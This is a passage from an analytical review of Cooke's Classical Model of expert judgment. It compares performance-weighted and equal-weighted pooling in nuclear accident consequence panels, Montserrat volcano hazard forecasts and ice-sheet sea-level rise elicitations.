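| Internal dose | 55 | 0.85 | 0.11 | 0.73 |
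| Early health effects | 15 | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.0001 |
| Transfer in animals | 8 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| Transfer in soil and plants | 31 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

These scores come from the same seed questions the analysts used to choose the performance weights. The comparison therefore favours performance weights and cannot show how either method would do on new questions.

The panels' scores also need to be compared with care because their tests differed in severity. Some experts skipped seeds, so the analysts scored everyone on a panel as if there had been only as many seeds as its least complete expert answered. That reduced the effective number of seeds from 55 to 28 for the internal-dose panel and from eight to six for the animal panel. With six seeds, only gross errors produce a low score, so the animal panel's 0.55 for equal weights is weak evidence that equal weighting worked.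 The software of the time had trouble with very low scores, so 0.001 and 0.0001 are best read as "close to zero".

The individual experts did poorly despite the training. Only six of the 47 sets of seed answers had a calibration score above 0.05, about half the share that Colson and Cooke found in later studies.

Pooling the experts' distributions improved calibration on some panels. All seven scored experts on early health effects had a calibration score of 0.0001, but a weighted average of their distributions scored 0.23. The average did better because it was less concentrated than any individual expert's distributions. Its information score was 0.22, while the experts' scores ranged from 0.41 to 1.38. The pooled ranges are therefore more trustworthy than any expert's, but less precise.

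Cooke and Goossens judge that equal weighting was not dramatically worse for dispersion, internal dose and transfer in animals, and that a decision-maker who cared most about political consensus could have used it there without raising questions about performance. They consider the evidence against it strong for deposition and early health effects. But the early-health score of 0.07 would pass a conventional 5% test, so the case against equal weighting rests on the two deposition results.

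### Why equal weights failed on dry deposition

Dry deposition is the settling of particles and gases onto surfaces without rain. Modellers describe it with a deposition velocity. Multiplying this velocity by the concentration in the air gives the amount that lands on each square metre per second.

The seeds were measured deposition velocities. Cooke and Goossens report that 13 of the 14 true values fell above the median of the equal-weighted distribution. If the medians had been right and the seeds independent, there would be only about a 1 in 1,100 chance of at most one value falling below them. Wider ranges would not have helped much, because with 13 of 14 values on the same side of the medians, the score could not exceed about 0.006.

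The equal-weighted medians were therefore too low, at least for the seeds. A model that used such values would tend to underestimate how much contamination settles on the ground near the reactor and overestimate how much travels further away.

There are two reasons not to apply this result directly to the target questions. The seed measurements did not match the study's combinations of material, particle size, wind speed and surface. Deposition measurements may also share methods or conditions, so one mistake about those could put many true values on the same side. The odds of one in 1,100 would then overstate the evidence.

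One expert did well on the same 14 seeds, scoring 0.52, while none of the others scored above 0.001. The performance-weighted result consisted entirely of that expert's answers. When Cooke and Goossens removed the expert and recalculated the weights, the calibration score fell to 0.05, and they call the result's robustness "marginal". One expert also received all the weight on the animal panel, but removing that person lowered the score only from 0.75 to 0.64.

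Of the eight deposition experts, the successful one gave distributions that differed least from the panel's average and were also the least concentrated. Part of this expert's success may have come from admitting more uncertainty than the others did.

### The soil panel

On transfer in soil and plants, every scored expert got 0.0001, and so did the performance-weighted and equal-weighted combinations of their answers. Cooke and Goossens considered whether using 31 seed questions had made the test too severe. They recalculated the combinations' scores as if there had been only ten questions, but the results were still poor, at 0.04 for performance weights and 0.01 for equal weights.

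Britain's National Radiological Protection Board had picked both the experts and the seed questions. A later reanalysis produced no satisfactory explanation, and Cooke and Goossens concluded that the cause was "simply" the small number of experts and bad luck.

That is possible if it means the project happened to pick four people who were bad at this task. It is less convincing if it means four good experts were unlucky with the seed questions, unless those questions shared some peculiarity that the reanalysis missed. Either way, no weighting could have fixed the problem, because nobody on the panel had done well enough to deserve the weight. The seed questions were still useful, because without them the panel's answers would have looked as reliable as anyone else's.

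### Why the sponsors used equal weights

Although most of the panels had performance scores, the sponsors weighted experts equally in every panel. Goossens and colleagues attribute this to "programmatic reasons", which suggests that the choice was administrative rather than based on evidence about which method worked better. They accept that only performance justifies giving one expert more weight than another.

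Cooke and Goossens describe the project as an example of political consensus, which suited work with two sponsors on two continents. Cooke later recalled "a complex mating ritual between the European and American teams".

Performance weights would also have been awkward to apply. The cancer panel had no scores when the work was done, so the sponsors would have needed equal weights for that panel anyway. On dry deposition, one anonymous expert would have determined how fast fallout reached the ground in both the American and the European model. That would have been hard to defend to the other seven experts, even if that one's answers were the best available.

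The drawback of equal weighting was wider ranges. In one example from Goossens and colleagues, experts estimated the fraction of strontium in soil that would be unavailable to plants after one year. Their medians were far apart, so the equal-weighted range had to span them. For resuspension, in which wind lifts deposited material back into the air, the top of the combined range was more than 10,000 times the bottom.

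A wide range can be justified. The cancer panel's combined median was about ten deaths for every 100 people who received a high dose of one gray, a unit of absorbed radiation, with a 90% range from 3.5 to 28.5. Four existing estimates, including the value then used in COSYMA, ran only from about 5 to 12. Cooke and Goossens point out that the spread of published estimates does not measure uncertainty, since each is someone's best guess. The panel's range may well have reflected what was known more accurately, but nobody could check this without seed results.

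### Representing a whole field

The NRC's guidance on earthquake hazard, NUREG/CR-6372 (1997), is meant to produce a census of views across the whole expert community. A lone outlier on a panel of five may therefore get a weight of only 1/100, according to a passage that Cooke and Goossens quote from it.

A panel of five is a very small sample of a profession, and its one dissenter may hold a view that only one specialist in a hundred shares. An equal weight of 1/5 would then overstate support for that view by a factor of 20. The guidance therefore allows analysts to reduce the dissenter's weight even when they consider that expert no less credible than the other panellists.

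The choice of weights can change the answer a great deal. Suppose four experts put the yearly chance of dangerous shaking at a site at 1 in 10,000, and a fifth puts it at 1 in 100. With equal weights, the average is about 1 in 480, and almost all of it comes from the fifth expert. If the fifth expert's weight is 1/100, the average is about 1 in 5,000. A plant designed on the assumption that the chance is 1 in 5,000 might not be strong enough if it is 1 in 480.

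This makes sense if the regulator wants to know what seismologists think. It also prevents the result from depending on which experts with unusual views accepted the invitation. However, someone has to judge how common each view is, and the most common view may be wrong. On dry deposition, seven of the eight experts scored close to zero. The eighth expert's answers were close to the panel's average, so a census would have given no reason to raise or lower that expert's influence.

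### How regulators have used the answers

The European Commission later ran the panels' distributions through COSYMA in a full uncertainty analysis of the model's predictions. The NRC's *Synthesis of Distributions Representing Important Non-Site-Specific Parameters in Off-Site Consequence Analyses* (2013) turned the experts' answers into inputs that analysts could use for any site. Sandia, which prepared the report, again weighted the experts equally. It wanted ranges that would "fairly represent the divergent opinions of the experts" while staying physically possible.

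The synthesis has a section on concentration ratios, which compare the radioactivity in a crop with that in the soil it grew in. The soil and plant panel had assessed these ratios, so its failure on the seed questions does not seem to have ruled out using this kind of input.

The NRC has also accepted less formal methods. Its study of a prolonged loss of power at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania used expert judgment with limited external peer review. The study was the first integrated uncertainty analysis in the NRC's programme of modern reactor accident studies, covering both the progress of the accident inside the plant and the consequences outside.

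Neither the synthesis nor the earthquake guidance makes equal weighting compulsory. Both are NUREG-series reports, and the NRC states in the synthesis that binding requirements appear only in laws, regulations, licences and orders, not in that series. It adds that contractors' reports in the series do not necessarily express its views. The synthesis is evidence that equal weights have been good enough for the NRC's own analyses, but it does not prevent anyone from submitting a study that uses performance weights.

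## Volcanic hazard: Montserrat and later volcano panels

A panel's forecast of what a volcano will do in the next 12 months can be checked a year later, whereas most of the nuclear panels' answers may never be tested because they estimated what would follow a major accident. The main record of such volcano forecasts comes from Montserrat, a small Caribbean island where scientists have used the Classical Model since the 1990s to advise on the Soufrière Hills volcano.

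### The dispute on Guadeloupe

Willy Aspinall brought the method to volcanoes because of events on the nearby island of Guadeloupe, as Aspinall (2006) recounts in *Structured Elicitation of Expert Judgment for Probabilistic Hazard and Risk Assessment*. In 1976 Guadeloupe's volcano, La Soufrière, showed signs of unrest. The authorities remembered the 1902 eruption on Martinique, which had killed as many as 29,000 people, and ordered an evacuation. The feared eruption never came, and Sparks and Aspinall (2004) report in *Volcanic Activity* that the evacuation lasted three months and cost several hundred million dollars.

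The scientists had quarrelled in public throughout. One group, led by Haroun Tazieff, judged that no major eruption was coming, while others thought that one might endanger more than 70,000 people. Tazieff was right in a sense, but Sparks and Aspinall think the cautious group better understood how little anyone knew. They conclude that volcanologists should give probabilities, since someone who gives a 30% chance of an eruption is not proved wrong if none happens.

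In 1994 Aspinall and Gordon Woo suggested using the Classical Model in a future crisis. One began the following year, when Soufrière Hills became active after about 400 years of quiet. The volcano takes up a third of Montserrat, which covers only about 80 square kilometres. The scientists monitoring it came from different specialisms and disagreed about what it would do, and not all of them were involved throughout. According to Aspinall, this was the first volcanic emergency in which anyone used a formal procedure to collect experts' judgments.

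### From probabilities to evacuations

The main danger on Montserrat is a pyroclastic flow, a fast avalanche of hot gas and ash that forms when part of the volcano's lava dome collapses. In June 1997 one of these flows killed 19 people inside the exclusion zone. The first full risk assessment followed in December. Scientists began it at a meeting in Antigua and continued it in the UK and on Montserrat, according to the Montserrat Volcano Observatory.

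Aspinall and Wadge (2015), in *Risk assessment case history*, describe how a Risk Assessment Panel, which included observatory staff and outside experts, updated the assessment whenever the volcano's activity changed significantly. In 2003 a Scientific Advisory Committee appointed by the UK government replaced the panel and usually met every six months. The experts considered 10 to 30 scenarios at a time, such as a large dome collapse or an explosion, and mostly gave probabilities for the next year. A forecast lapsed early if a significant event changed the conditions it assumed.

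Analysts then used these probabilities in a computer simulation of thousands of possible futures and counted the deaths in each. Within a few weeks the committee published a full technical report and a summary of four or five pages. It gave the risk to a resident of each area as odds, such as a 1 in 1,000 chance of being killed by the volcano in the next year, and compared them with the risks of everyday hazards and occupations. Officials on the island liked this comparison.

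In 2002 the volcano's growing dome threatened to collapse towards the Belham Valley, a residential area to the north-west. Past flows and computer models suggested that a collapse of 3 million cubic metres would probably reach the lower valley, and that one of 10 million would reach the sea. No model could estimate how likely such a collapse was in the next six months, so the panel's experts had to judge this for the decision about the valley.

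They considered which way the dome was growing, because collapses tend to go in that direction. They also considered that heavy rain could set off a collapse, and that the eruption might stop or the dome might collapse in another direction first. The simulation combined their answers with historical evidence that pyroclastic flows kill about 90% of the people in their path. In the simulation, evacuating the valley cut the risk of mass casualties on the island by a factor of ten, to below the risk from hurricanes.

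The authorities evacuated the area on 8 October 2002. On 12 July 2003 a huge collapse went east instead, which removed the threat, and residents returned in August. This outcome does not show that the evacuation was a mistake or that the probabilities were right.

The panel's overall influence on decisions is hard to judge. Aspinall and Wadge write that few if any changes to the zone boundaries can be traced directly to its advice, although most were consistent with the risks it had estimated. The observatory gave the day-to-day advice, and officials did not formally report the reasons for their decisions to the committee. As of 2014, the volcano had killed nobody since June 1997. Aspinall and Wadge credit measures informed by the risk assessments, and say that several later flows could easily have hurt people if officials had not updated the access restrictions. That seems plausible, but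 about two-thirds of the population had also left the island.

### Did the forecasts come true?

Aspinall and Wadge compared 110 of the panel's probabilities with what happened. Their chapter summarises a longer review, published in 2014, of the risk assessments made between 1997 and 2011. They used the Brier skill score, a measure from weather forecasting. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The skill score compares this with the Brier score of a baseline forecast:

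skill score = 1 − (panel's Brier score ÷ baseline's Brier score)

A perfect forecaster scores 1, and a negative score means that the baseline did better.

Aspinall's lecture slides, *Some Case Histories of Expert Elicitation* (2013), include a typical question. The committee had to state the probability that the volcano's first significant development in the next year would be a return of flowing lava, and its central answer was 34.1%. A baseline forecast of 50% would have a Brier score of 0.25 whether or not the event occurred. If the event did not occur, the committee's Brier score would be 0.341² = 0.116, and its skill score against that baseline would be 0.53. If the event did occur, the scores would be 0.434 and −0.74.

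The panel had a positive skill score on 84 of the 110 forecasts, or 76%. Of the 75 forecasts that Aspinall classed as critical to life, 61 had positive scores, which is 81%, though he and Wadge give it as 83%. Of the other 35, 23 had positive scores, or 66%. Some of the failures concerned life-threatening scenarios, and in his slides Aspinall attributes these to caution. He presumably means that the panel erred on the safe side by giving some dangerous events too high a probability.

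These results are encouraging, but the panel's forecasts only had to beat an "uninformed" forecast, whose probabilities Aspinall and Wadge do not give in the chapter. If that forecast gave every hazard a 50% chance, someone who always said 49% would have earned a positive score each time a hazard did not occur. Counting positive scores also ignores how large each score was, even though one confident mistake can outweigh many small successes. A better baseline would be how often each kind of event had already happened at Soufrière Hills or at similar volcanoes.

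The 110 forecasts also provide less evidence than 110 independent tests would. The committee made 12-month forecasts about every six months, so one quiet year could count as a success for two sets of forecasts about the same hazards. The people who scored the forecasts had helped run the panel.

Aspinall and Wadge add that no hazard had surprised the scientists and no event had been larger or more intense than their scenarios allowed for. This matters because an unforeseen hazard could have killed people in areas thought to be safe. But a panel can also keep events within its scenarios by making its worst case very bad.

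None of these comparisons shows whether performance weights helped. The forecasts also drew on monitoring data, computer models and long discussions, and an equal-weighted panel might have beaten the same baseline just as often. Recalculating the 110 probabilities with equal weights and scoring them again would test this, but Aspinall and Wadge do not report doing so. In 2013 Aspinall still listed the choice between optimised and equal weights as an open issue.

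### What the seed questions showed

The evidence on the weights comes from the seed questions. Cooke and Goossens list the scores of seven volcano panels. Two were for Montserrat, and four covered Sete Cidades in the Azores, Teide in Tenerife, Vesuvius, and Guadeloupe. The seventh, a panel of 45 experts, is recorded only as "Volcrisk".

| Panel | Experts | Seeds | Calibration, performance weights | Calibration, equal weights | Information, performance weights | Information, equal weights |
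|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montserrat, first panel | 11 | 8 | 0.66 | 0.53 | 1.91 | 0.82 |
| Montserrat, follow-up | 77 | 5 | 0.61 | 0.39 | 3.12 | 1.15 |
| Sete Cidades | 19 | 10 | 0.79 | 0.11 | 2.71 | 0.84 |
| Teide | 17 | 10 | 0.71 | 0.11 | 2.18 | 1.68 |
| Vesuvius | 14 | 10 | 0.68 | 0.47 | 2.43 | 1.49 |
| Guadeloupe | 9 | 10 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 2.16 | 1.18 |
| Volcrisk | 45 | 10 | 0.83 | 0.11 | 0.77 | 0.56 |

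The first Montserrat panel answered eight seed questions and five target questions, and one expert received all the weight. Cooke and Goossens do not describe the seed questions, so readers cannot tell from the scores alone how closely those questions resembled the target questions.

With so few seed questions, only a few calibration scores are possible, so one can often work out from a score where the true values fell. On the first panel, 0.66 is the score for an expert whose 90% ranges missed one of the eight true values, with the other seven split four and three around the medians. Equal weighting's 0.53 fits ranges that caught all eight, split five and three. The difference in calibration is trivial, and the top expert's main advantage was precision. The gap in information scores is roughly what would result from shrinking every range to a third of its width.

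The follow-up panel had many experts but only five seed questions, and again one expert received all the weight. That expert's score of 0.61 is consistent with one miss in five. Equal weighting scored 0.39, which is consistent with no misses but four of the five true values on the same side of the medians. If one of those four had fallen on the other side, equal weighting would have scored 0.74 and beaten the chosen expert.

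Five seeds can expose an expert who is wrong nearly every time, but not much else. An expert whose 90% ranges missed two of the five true values, one on each side, would still score 0.33. The large number of experts makes the problem worse, because it makes it more likely that someone will score well by luck. If all 77 had been so overconfident that their 90% ranges caught the true value only 30% of the time, about one of them would still be expected to score 0.61 or higher. This assumes that the seeds were independent and that the values they caught were equally likely to fall on either side of their medians. The test therefore could not show whether the winner was very good.

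Taken together, the panels provide better evidence. On every panel except Sete Cidades, the equal-weighted score is consistent with all the true values falling inside the 90% ranges. If so, those ranges missed none of the 53 true values, when accurate ranges should have missed about five. The performance-weighted ranges seem to have missed eight. Equal weighting therefore gave ranges that were too wide, while performance weighting came closer to the right width and was more informative on all seven panels.

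Ranges that are too wide make extreme outcomes look more likely than they are, which could lead officials to keep people out of their homes longer than necessary. But a conventional 5% test would not reject equal weighting on any of these panels, so the case against equal weighting is weaker here than for the nuclear panel on deposition. As with the nuclear panels, reusing the seed questions also makes performance weighting look better than it is.

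On some panels, the weighted combination of experts had a much higher calibration score than the best individual. At Guadeloupe the combination scored 0.49 and the best individual 0.0008. At Teide the scores were 0.71 and 0.05.

### Forecasts from a month to 100,000 years

Later projects differ greatly in how soon anyone can check their results. *Forecasting volcanic eruptions on White Island in the next month* (Christophersen, 2017) reports a New Zealand workshop in which experts estimated the probabilities for a model of eruptions one month ahead. Christophersen published all their original answers, so others can reanalyse them. One-month forecasts could build up a record much faster than the forecasts for Montserrat. *Structured elicitation at Piton de la Fournaise volcano* (Tadini and colleagues, 2022) calls Montserrat the classic success of structured elicitation in a volcanic crisis.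 Tadini and colleagues ran their own exercise for a volcano on La Réunion, using eruption scenarios that unfolded in real time.

Other panels deal with events that may not happen for a very long time. At Vesuvius, experts estimated the chance that pyroclastic flows from one type of explosive eruption would enter each sector around the volcano. Their central estimate was 95% for one sector (range 67% to 99.9%) and 45% for another (range 10% to 84%). Only an eruption of that type could test these figures, and a single eruption would provide little evidence about whether 45% was right. In Japan, Aspinall helped run an elicitation on where to bury radioactive waste, for which analysts modelled volcanic activity over the next 100,000 years. For panels like these, performance on the seed questions is the only check available.

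### Objections from volcanology

On the question about flowing lava, the Montserrat committee gave a central probability of 34.1%, with a range of 6.3% to 66.1%. Cooke and Goossens warn in their guide against asking for ranges around probabilities. Lava either returns or it does not, so the outcome cannot be checked against the range. Giving good ranges for measurable quantities therefore does not show that an expert can give good ranges for probabilities.

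Aspinall's 2006 chapter suggests specifying a class of similar cases, which is a partial answer. The experts could then estimate the proportion of volcanoes in a similar state that would start producing lava within a year. A range for that proportion is meaningful, although there may be too few similar volcanoes to check the estimate.

Experts may also know much more about some questions than others. In the work described in *Understanding causality and uncertainty in volcanic observations*, experts largely agreed on how to interpret a volcano's current behaviour but were much less clear about how it related to the long-term behaviour of similar volcanoes. If that is typical, seed questions about this month's earthquakes or gas readings would be a poor guide to which experts can forecast the next decade.

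Some volcanologists might prefer statistics on past eruptions to expert judgement. Sparks and Aspinall have some sympathy with this, and argue that statistical models deserve considerable weight because they reflect what volcanoes have actually done. They used records of 137 dome-building eruptions to estimate how long the one on Montserrat would last. When it had lasted 94 months, they put the chance that it would end within another six months at only 3%. But just 15 of the recorded eruptions had lasted more than five years, and the recorded end dates were often vague. Officials also could not use statistics of this kind to judge whether the dome would collapse into the Belham Valley.

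Sparks and Aspinall defend the weights by arguing that they favour people with good judgment in urgent situations over those with the most scholarship, and reduce the influence of overconfident or vocal members. The point about overconfidence is fair, since the seed questions measure it directly. The point about vocal members is weaker, because equal weighting would also have limited the most vocal person on the first panel to one-eleventh of the total weight, whereas performance weighting gave one person all of it.

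The procedure also takes time, which is scarce in an emergency. Aspinall and Wadge call it "stimulating but also burdensome", so they limit the number of scenarios. In a 2006 chapter, Aspinall noted that an elicitation for volcano monitoring can be done in less time than the months other studies need. But in 2013 he still listed the time and effort as an open issue, along with who should choose the seeds.

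Sparks and Aspinall warn that volcanologists may one day have to defend their advice in court, and it is not clear that a formal elicitation would help them. Aspinall describes a study that estimated deaths for Kuwait's compensation claim after the first Gulf War. Performance weights gave 35 deaths and equal weights gave 82. The UN commission hearing the claim refused to admit this form of evidence, on the grounds that it was "not actual data".

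## Sea-level rise from melting ice sheets

Nobody can check a forecast of sea level in 2100 for another 74 years, so a panel making one depends on its seed questions even more than the Montserrat committee did. Two studies have used the Classical Model to estimate how much water the Greenland and Antarctic ice sheets will add to the sea this century. Bamber and Aspinall (2013), in *An expert judgement assessment of future sea level rise*, surveyed 13 experts by questionnaire. Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2019), in *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment*, brought 22 experts together in two workshops. The choice of method matters most at the top of the range, which is also the part coastal planners care about most, because sea walls have to hold in the bad cases.

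### What the models left out

Greenland and Antarctica hold about 99.5% of the world's glacier ice, enough to raise sea level by roughly 65 metres. An ice sheet gains mass from snowfall (accumulation). It loses mass when meltwater runs off the surface, mainly in response to air temperature, and when ice flows into the sea (discharge). The rate of flow depends on ocean temperatures, how slippery the bed is, and the floating ice shelves that hold back the ice behind them.

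Early models simulated melting much better than ice flow. De Vries and van de Wal (2015), in *How to interpret expert judgment assessments of 21st century sea-level rise*, recall that in 2007 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) left the effect of changing ice flow out of its projections. Around the same time, other researchers were reporting rapid glacier retreat in south-east Greenland. Extending past trends was not a safe alternative to modelling, because measurements covering whole ice sheets began only in 1992 and neighbouring glaciers often responded quite differently to the same conditions.

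By 2018 the models had improved, but modelers disagreed about whether Antarctica's ice cliffs could collapse. Much of West Antarctica's ice rests on ground below sea level. If the floating ice shelves there broke up, they would expose tall cliffs that might fail under their own weight, one after another. Models that include this process give far higher estimates of sea-level rise than models that leave it out.

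### The 2013 survey and its four seeds

Bamber and Aspinall invited 26 leading experts in 2010. Fourteen replied, and 13 of them answered the same questions again in 2012. The experts gave 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles for how fast each ice sheet would be raising sea level in 2100, assuming the climate they expected. Together they expected warming of about 3.5 °C above pre-industrial levels.

The weights came from only four seed questions. For one of them, which Bamber and colleagues quote in the supplement to the 2019 study, the experts had to estimate how much mass Iceland's nine main glaciers and ice caps had gained or lost per square metre in 2009/10, averaged across all nine. This is a reasonable seed question because a glaciologist could reason towards the figure without knowing it.

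Bamber and Aspinall acknowledge that four questions are very few. An expert whose 90% ranges missed two of the four true values, with one value above its range and one below, would still have a calibration score of 0.25.

The performance-weighted median was 5.4 mm a year in 2100, with a 5% chance of 17.6 mm or more. To turn these rates into a total, Bamber and Aspinall assumed the rate would increase linearly from the recent 0.9 mm a year. That gave a median rise of 29 cm from the ice sheets between 2010 and 2100, with a 90% range of 10 to 84 cm. Adding mountain glaciers and the expansion of warming seawater gave a total range of 33 to 132 cm.

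The experts also judged whether the ice loss of the previous decade was a long-term trend or a natural fluctuation. Their combined probability of a long-term trend was about 60% in both 2010 and 2012 with equal weights, but 34% in 2010 and 50% in 2012 with performance weights. The choice of weights therefore determined which explanation looked more likely in 2010, and four seed questions are weak grounds for preferring either answer.

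### The argument over 84 centimetres

De Vries and van de Wal reanalysed the survey and concluded that the 84 cm figure was much less firm than it looked. Bamber, Aspinall and Cooke (2016) defended it in *A commentary on "how to interpret expert judgment assessments"*.

One criticism concerned the curve that Bamber and Aspinall had drawn through each set of three quantiles. They used a lognormal distribution, which has a long upper tail and needs a lowest possible value, but nobody had asked the experts for one. When de Vries and van de Wal chose the lowest value that made the curve fit all three quantiles exactly, the 95% quantile for total sea-level rise increased from 84 to 117 cm. When they set the lowest value at −3 mm a year for every ice sheet, the 95% quantile was 70 cm.

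Bamber, Aspinall and Cooke replied that their software fitted the curve without any outside decision about the lowest value, though they accepted that other curves were possible. That does not really answer the criticism, because the software still fitted a curve that the experts had not specified. *Probabilistic inversion of expert assessments to inform projections about Antarctic ice sheet responses* reports a similar problem. Its projections of the Antarctic contribution, especially in the tails, depended considerably on whether the analysts read the experts' answers as uniform, beta or normal distributions.

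De Vries and van de Wal also objected that the experts gave rates for single ice sheets in a single year, while the headline figure was a total for three ice sheets over 90 years. Calculating the total from those rates required the straight-line assumption and a set of correlations between the ice sheets, neither of which came directly from the experts' numbers. If all three ice sheets were perfectly correlated, the 95% quantile for the rate in 2100 would rise by more than 5 mm a year. The 2016 reply does not address either assumption.

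The third dispute was about disagreement within the panel. The performance-weighted 95% quantiles for both parts of Antarctica were far above those most experts had given. De Vries and van de Wal attributed this to a few experts who gave very high estimates and happened to receive a lot of weight. They thought the result should show how little the experts agreed.

Bamber, Aspinall and Cooke defended the weighting by comparing it to climate modellers' practice of giving less weight to models that reproduce past temperatures badly. They added that the panel had not split into two camps with ranges that did not overlap, and that they would have gone back to the experts if it had. The principle is sound, but with only four seed questions, luck could easily have determined which experts set the top of the range.

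They also corrected a mistake by de Vries and van de Wal, who had written that the weights drew on the experts' ratings of their own expertise. The survey had collected such ratings, but the analysis did not use them.

Finally, de Vries and van de Wal proposed their own method, which treats all the experts equally. They drew a low, a middle and a high value for each ice sheet at random from the spread of the experts' answers, built a distribution from these, and repeated the process 10,000 times. Each repetition produced a 95% quantile for total sea-level rise. The median of these quantiles was 53 cm, and half lay between 38 and 77 cm.

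The reply called this an unorthodox way of averaging quantiles, a method with a poor record on calibration. In *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence*, Cooke later tested quantile averaging on 49 studies and again found that it gave informative but less accurate distributions. The reply also objected that de Vries and van de Wal never defined the "level of consensus" their method was meant to preserve.

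The algebra in the reply does not seem to match what de Vries and van de Wal did. It assumes that they reduced the panel's answers to a single average, but they fitted a curve across the answers and kept the spread. Still, the objection is largely right about the 53 cm. That figure is close to the 95% quantile a typical panellist would give, so it leaves out the possibility that this panellist is wrong and a more worried colleague is right. A planner who wants a level with only a 5% chance of being exceeded needs to allow for that. The spread of 38 to 77 cm conveys some of this risk, but people who quote a single number will leave it out.

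### Twenty-two experts and sixteen seeds

The 2019 study fixed several of these weaknesses. Its organisers invited 31 experts, of whom 22 took part in early 2018 (13 in Washington and nine near London). They answered 16 seed questions, four times as many as in 2013. The target questions covered accumulation, runoff and discharge for Greenland, West Antarctica and East Antarctica.

The experts gave answers for two scenarios, in which warming levels off in 2100 at either 2 °C or 5 °C above pre-industrial temperatures. The organisers specified temperatures instead of emissions so that the answers would reflect the experts' views about ice and not about how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide.

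The experts also judged how the processes were connected. For example, if discharge from Greenland was above an expert's 95% quantile, how likely was runoff to be above its 95% quantile too? If the two were unrelated, the answer would be 5%. For three unrelated quantities, the chance of all of them exceeding their 95% quantiles would be 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000. But extreme warming could push several of them up together, which makes a very large total more likely. Including these connections raised the estimates by roughly 15%.

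The resulting forecasts for 2100, measured from 2000, were:

| Warming by 2100 | 5% | 50% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 °C | 3 cm | 26 cm | 81 cm |
| 5 °C | 7 cm | 51 cm | 178 cm |

With the other sources of sea-level rise included, the 95% quantile for 5 °C was more than two metres, and Bamber and colleagues recommended that planners consider scenarios above that level. The experts' ranges were also wider than in 2013, even at a lower temperature, apparently because they had learned over five years of research that the ice could behave in more ways.

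The panel's range for Antarctica in 2100 was higher than that of a statistical model without collapsing ice cliffs, but its median and 95% quantile were well below those of a version that included them.

### Who carried the weight

The organisers excluded two experts' answers because one expert had interpreted the three processes differently from the questionnaire and the other had misread the baseline values. The remaining 20 experts' calibration scores ranged from 0.00000001 to 0.52. The lowest score is consistent with 12 of the 16 true values falling outside an expert's 90% ranges, and the highest score is consistent with one value falling outside them.

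Eight experts, or 40% of the panel, scored above 0.01, which Resources describes as the usual share in comparable studies. The cut-off with the best combined score would have kept only two experts, numbers 3 and 14. Bamber and colleagues lowered it to 0.01 so that the result would represent more of the panel. The combined score fell only from 0.491 to 0.480, and experts 3 and 14 together still held 58% of the weight.

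The pooled distribution of the eight experts had a calibration score of 0.63, compared with 0.13 for all 20 weighted equally. The equal-weighted ranges contained all 16 true values, 11 of them on the same side of the medians, which is consistent with the lower score. A conventional 5% test would not reject the equal-weighted distribution, so the seed questions give no strong reason to distrust equal weights here, although they do suggest that the ranges were too wide.

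The choice of weights still changed the forecast. The table gives the ice sheets' contribution by 2100 with 5 °C of warming. These figures leave out the roughly 8 cm that the ice sheets would add if they kept losing ice at the 2000–2010 rate.

| Experts and weights | Processes | 5% | 50% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight experts, performance weights | Connected | −1 cm | 43 cm | 170 cm |
| Same eight, equal weights | Connected | −1 cm | 46 cm | 179 cm |
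| Two experts, performance weights | Independent | 1 cm | 51 cm | 130 cm |
| All 20, equal weights | Independent | 12 cm | 81 cm | 177 cm |

Once the organisers had chosen the eight experts, it hardly mattered how they divided the weight among them. Leaving out the other 12 mattered much more. The mean forecast was 63 cm for the eight and 86 cm for all 20, which implies that the 12 experts without weight expected about 100 cm on average. (Means can be compared across the table's two halves, because connections between processes do not affect the mean of a sum.)

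Part of that gap may come from four of the 22 experts mistakenly giving the total ice discharge instead of only the part that raises sea level. Ice that already sits below sea level displaces water, so not all of it raises the sea when it flows out. The organisers used an ice-sheet model to correct the answers of one of the four, who had a lot of weight, but apparently left the other three uncorrected. That would make the equal-weighted forecast somewhat too high.

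A pilot exercise with nine of the experts from the 2012 survey had shown a similar pattern. For 3 °C of warming, with the processes treated as independent, equal weights gave a median of 58 cm and a 95% quantile of 112 cm. Performance weights, which were based on seed questions about current glaciers and relied on two experts, almost halved the median to 31 cm and lowered the 95% quantile to 72 cm.

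### How an expert with no weight affects the score

Bamber and colleagues tested the 2019 result by removing the experts one at a time and recalculating. Expert 25 had a calibration score of 0.0004 and no weight, yet removing this person cut the pooled distribution's score from 0.63 to 0.37. Hanea and Nane had found a similar drop in their example from an ice-sheet panel.

The cause is probably the intrinsic range. An extreme answer widens this range and, with it, the outer 5% of every other expert's distribution. Removing the extreme answer shortens those tails and slightly narrows the pooled 90% range. The two scores are consistent with one true value that was just inside the pooled range falling just outside it after the range narrowed.

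Bamber and colleagues measured how much removing an expert changed the pooled distributions, using the same kind of relative information that the information score uses. Removing expert 25 changed them by only 0.01. Removing expert 3 left the calibration score at 0.63 but changed the distributions by 0.44, the largest shift. For comparison, the experts' own distributions differed from the equal-weighted average by 0.40 to 2.34.

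Bamber and colleagues call the results very robust, which is fair for most of the panel but overstated for expert 3. A client who wants to know how much the results depend on one expert should look at the forecasts rather than the calibration score, which can nearly halve when the forecast stays the same and can stay the same when the forecast changes a good deal.

With the best cut-off for each workshop's panel taken separately, the 95% quantile for 5 °C was 157 cm for the American experts and 198 cm for the Europeans, again without the 8 cm. Those totals are fairly close, but the experts who scored well on the seeds in the two panels disagreed about which ice sheet was the greater danger. The Americans' 95% quantile was 100 cm for Greenland and 68 cm for West Antarctica, while the Europeans' was 53 cm for Greenland and 106 cm for West Antarctica.

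### From today's glaciers to 2100

Everything above assumes that people who judge today's ice well will also judge the ice of 2100 well. Hanea and Nane call this one of the main assumptions of the Classical Model, and it is harder to rely on for ice sheets than for most subjects.

The best argument for performance weighting is that the seed questions test whether an expert's ranges are wide enough. Someone whose 90% ranges missed 12 of 16 measurable quantities is unlikely to have allowed enough room for surprises over the next 80 years. The seed questions therefore give good reason to distrust the lowest scorers, but less reason to trust the highest, because forecasting the collapse of an ice sheet also requires a correct view of processes that nobody has watched from start to finish. *Characterizing uncertain sea-level rise projections to support investment decisions* notes more generally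 that experts are hard to calibrate on phenomena that have never been observed.

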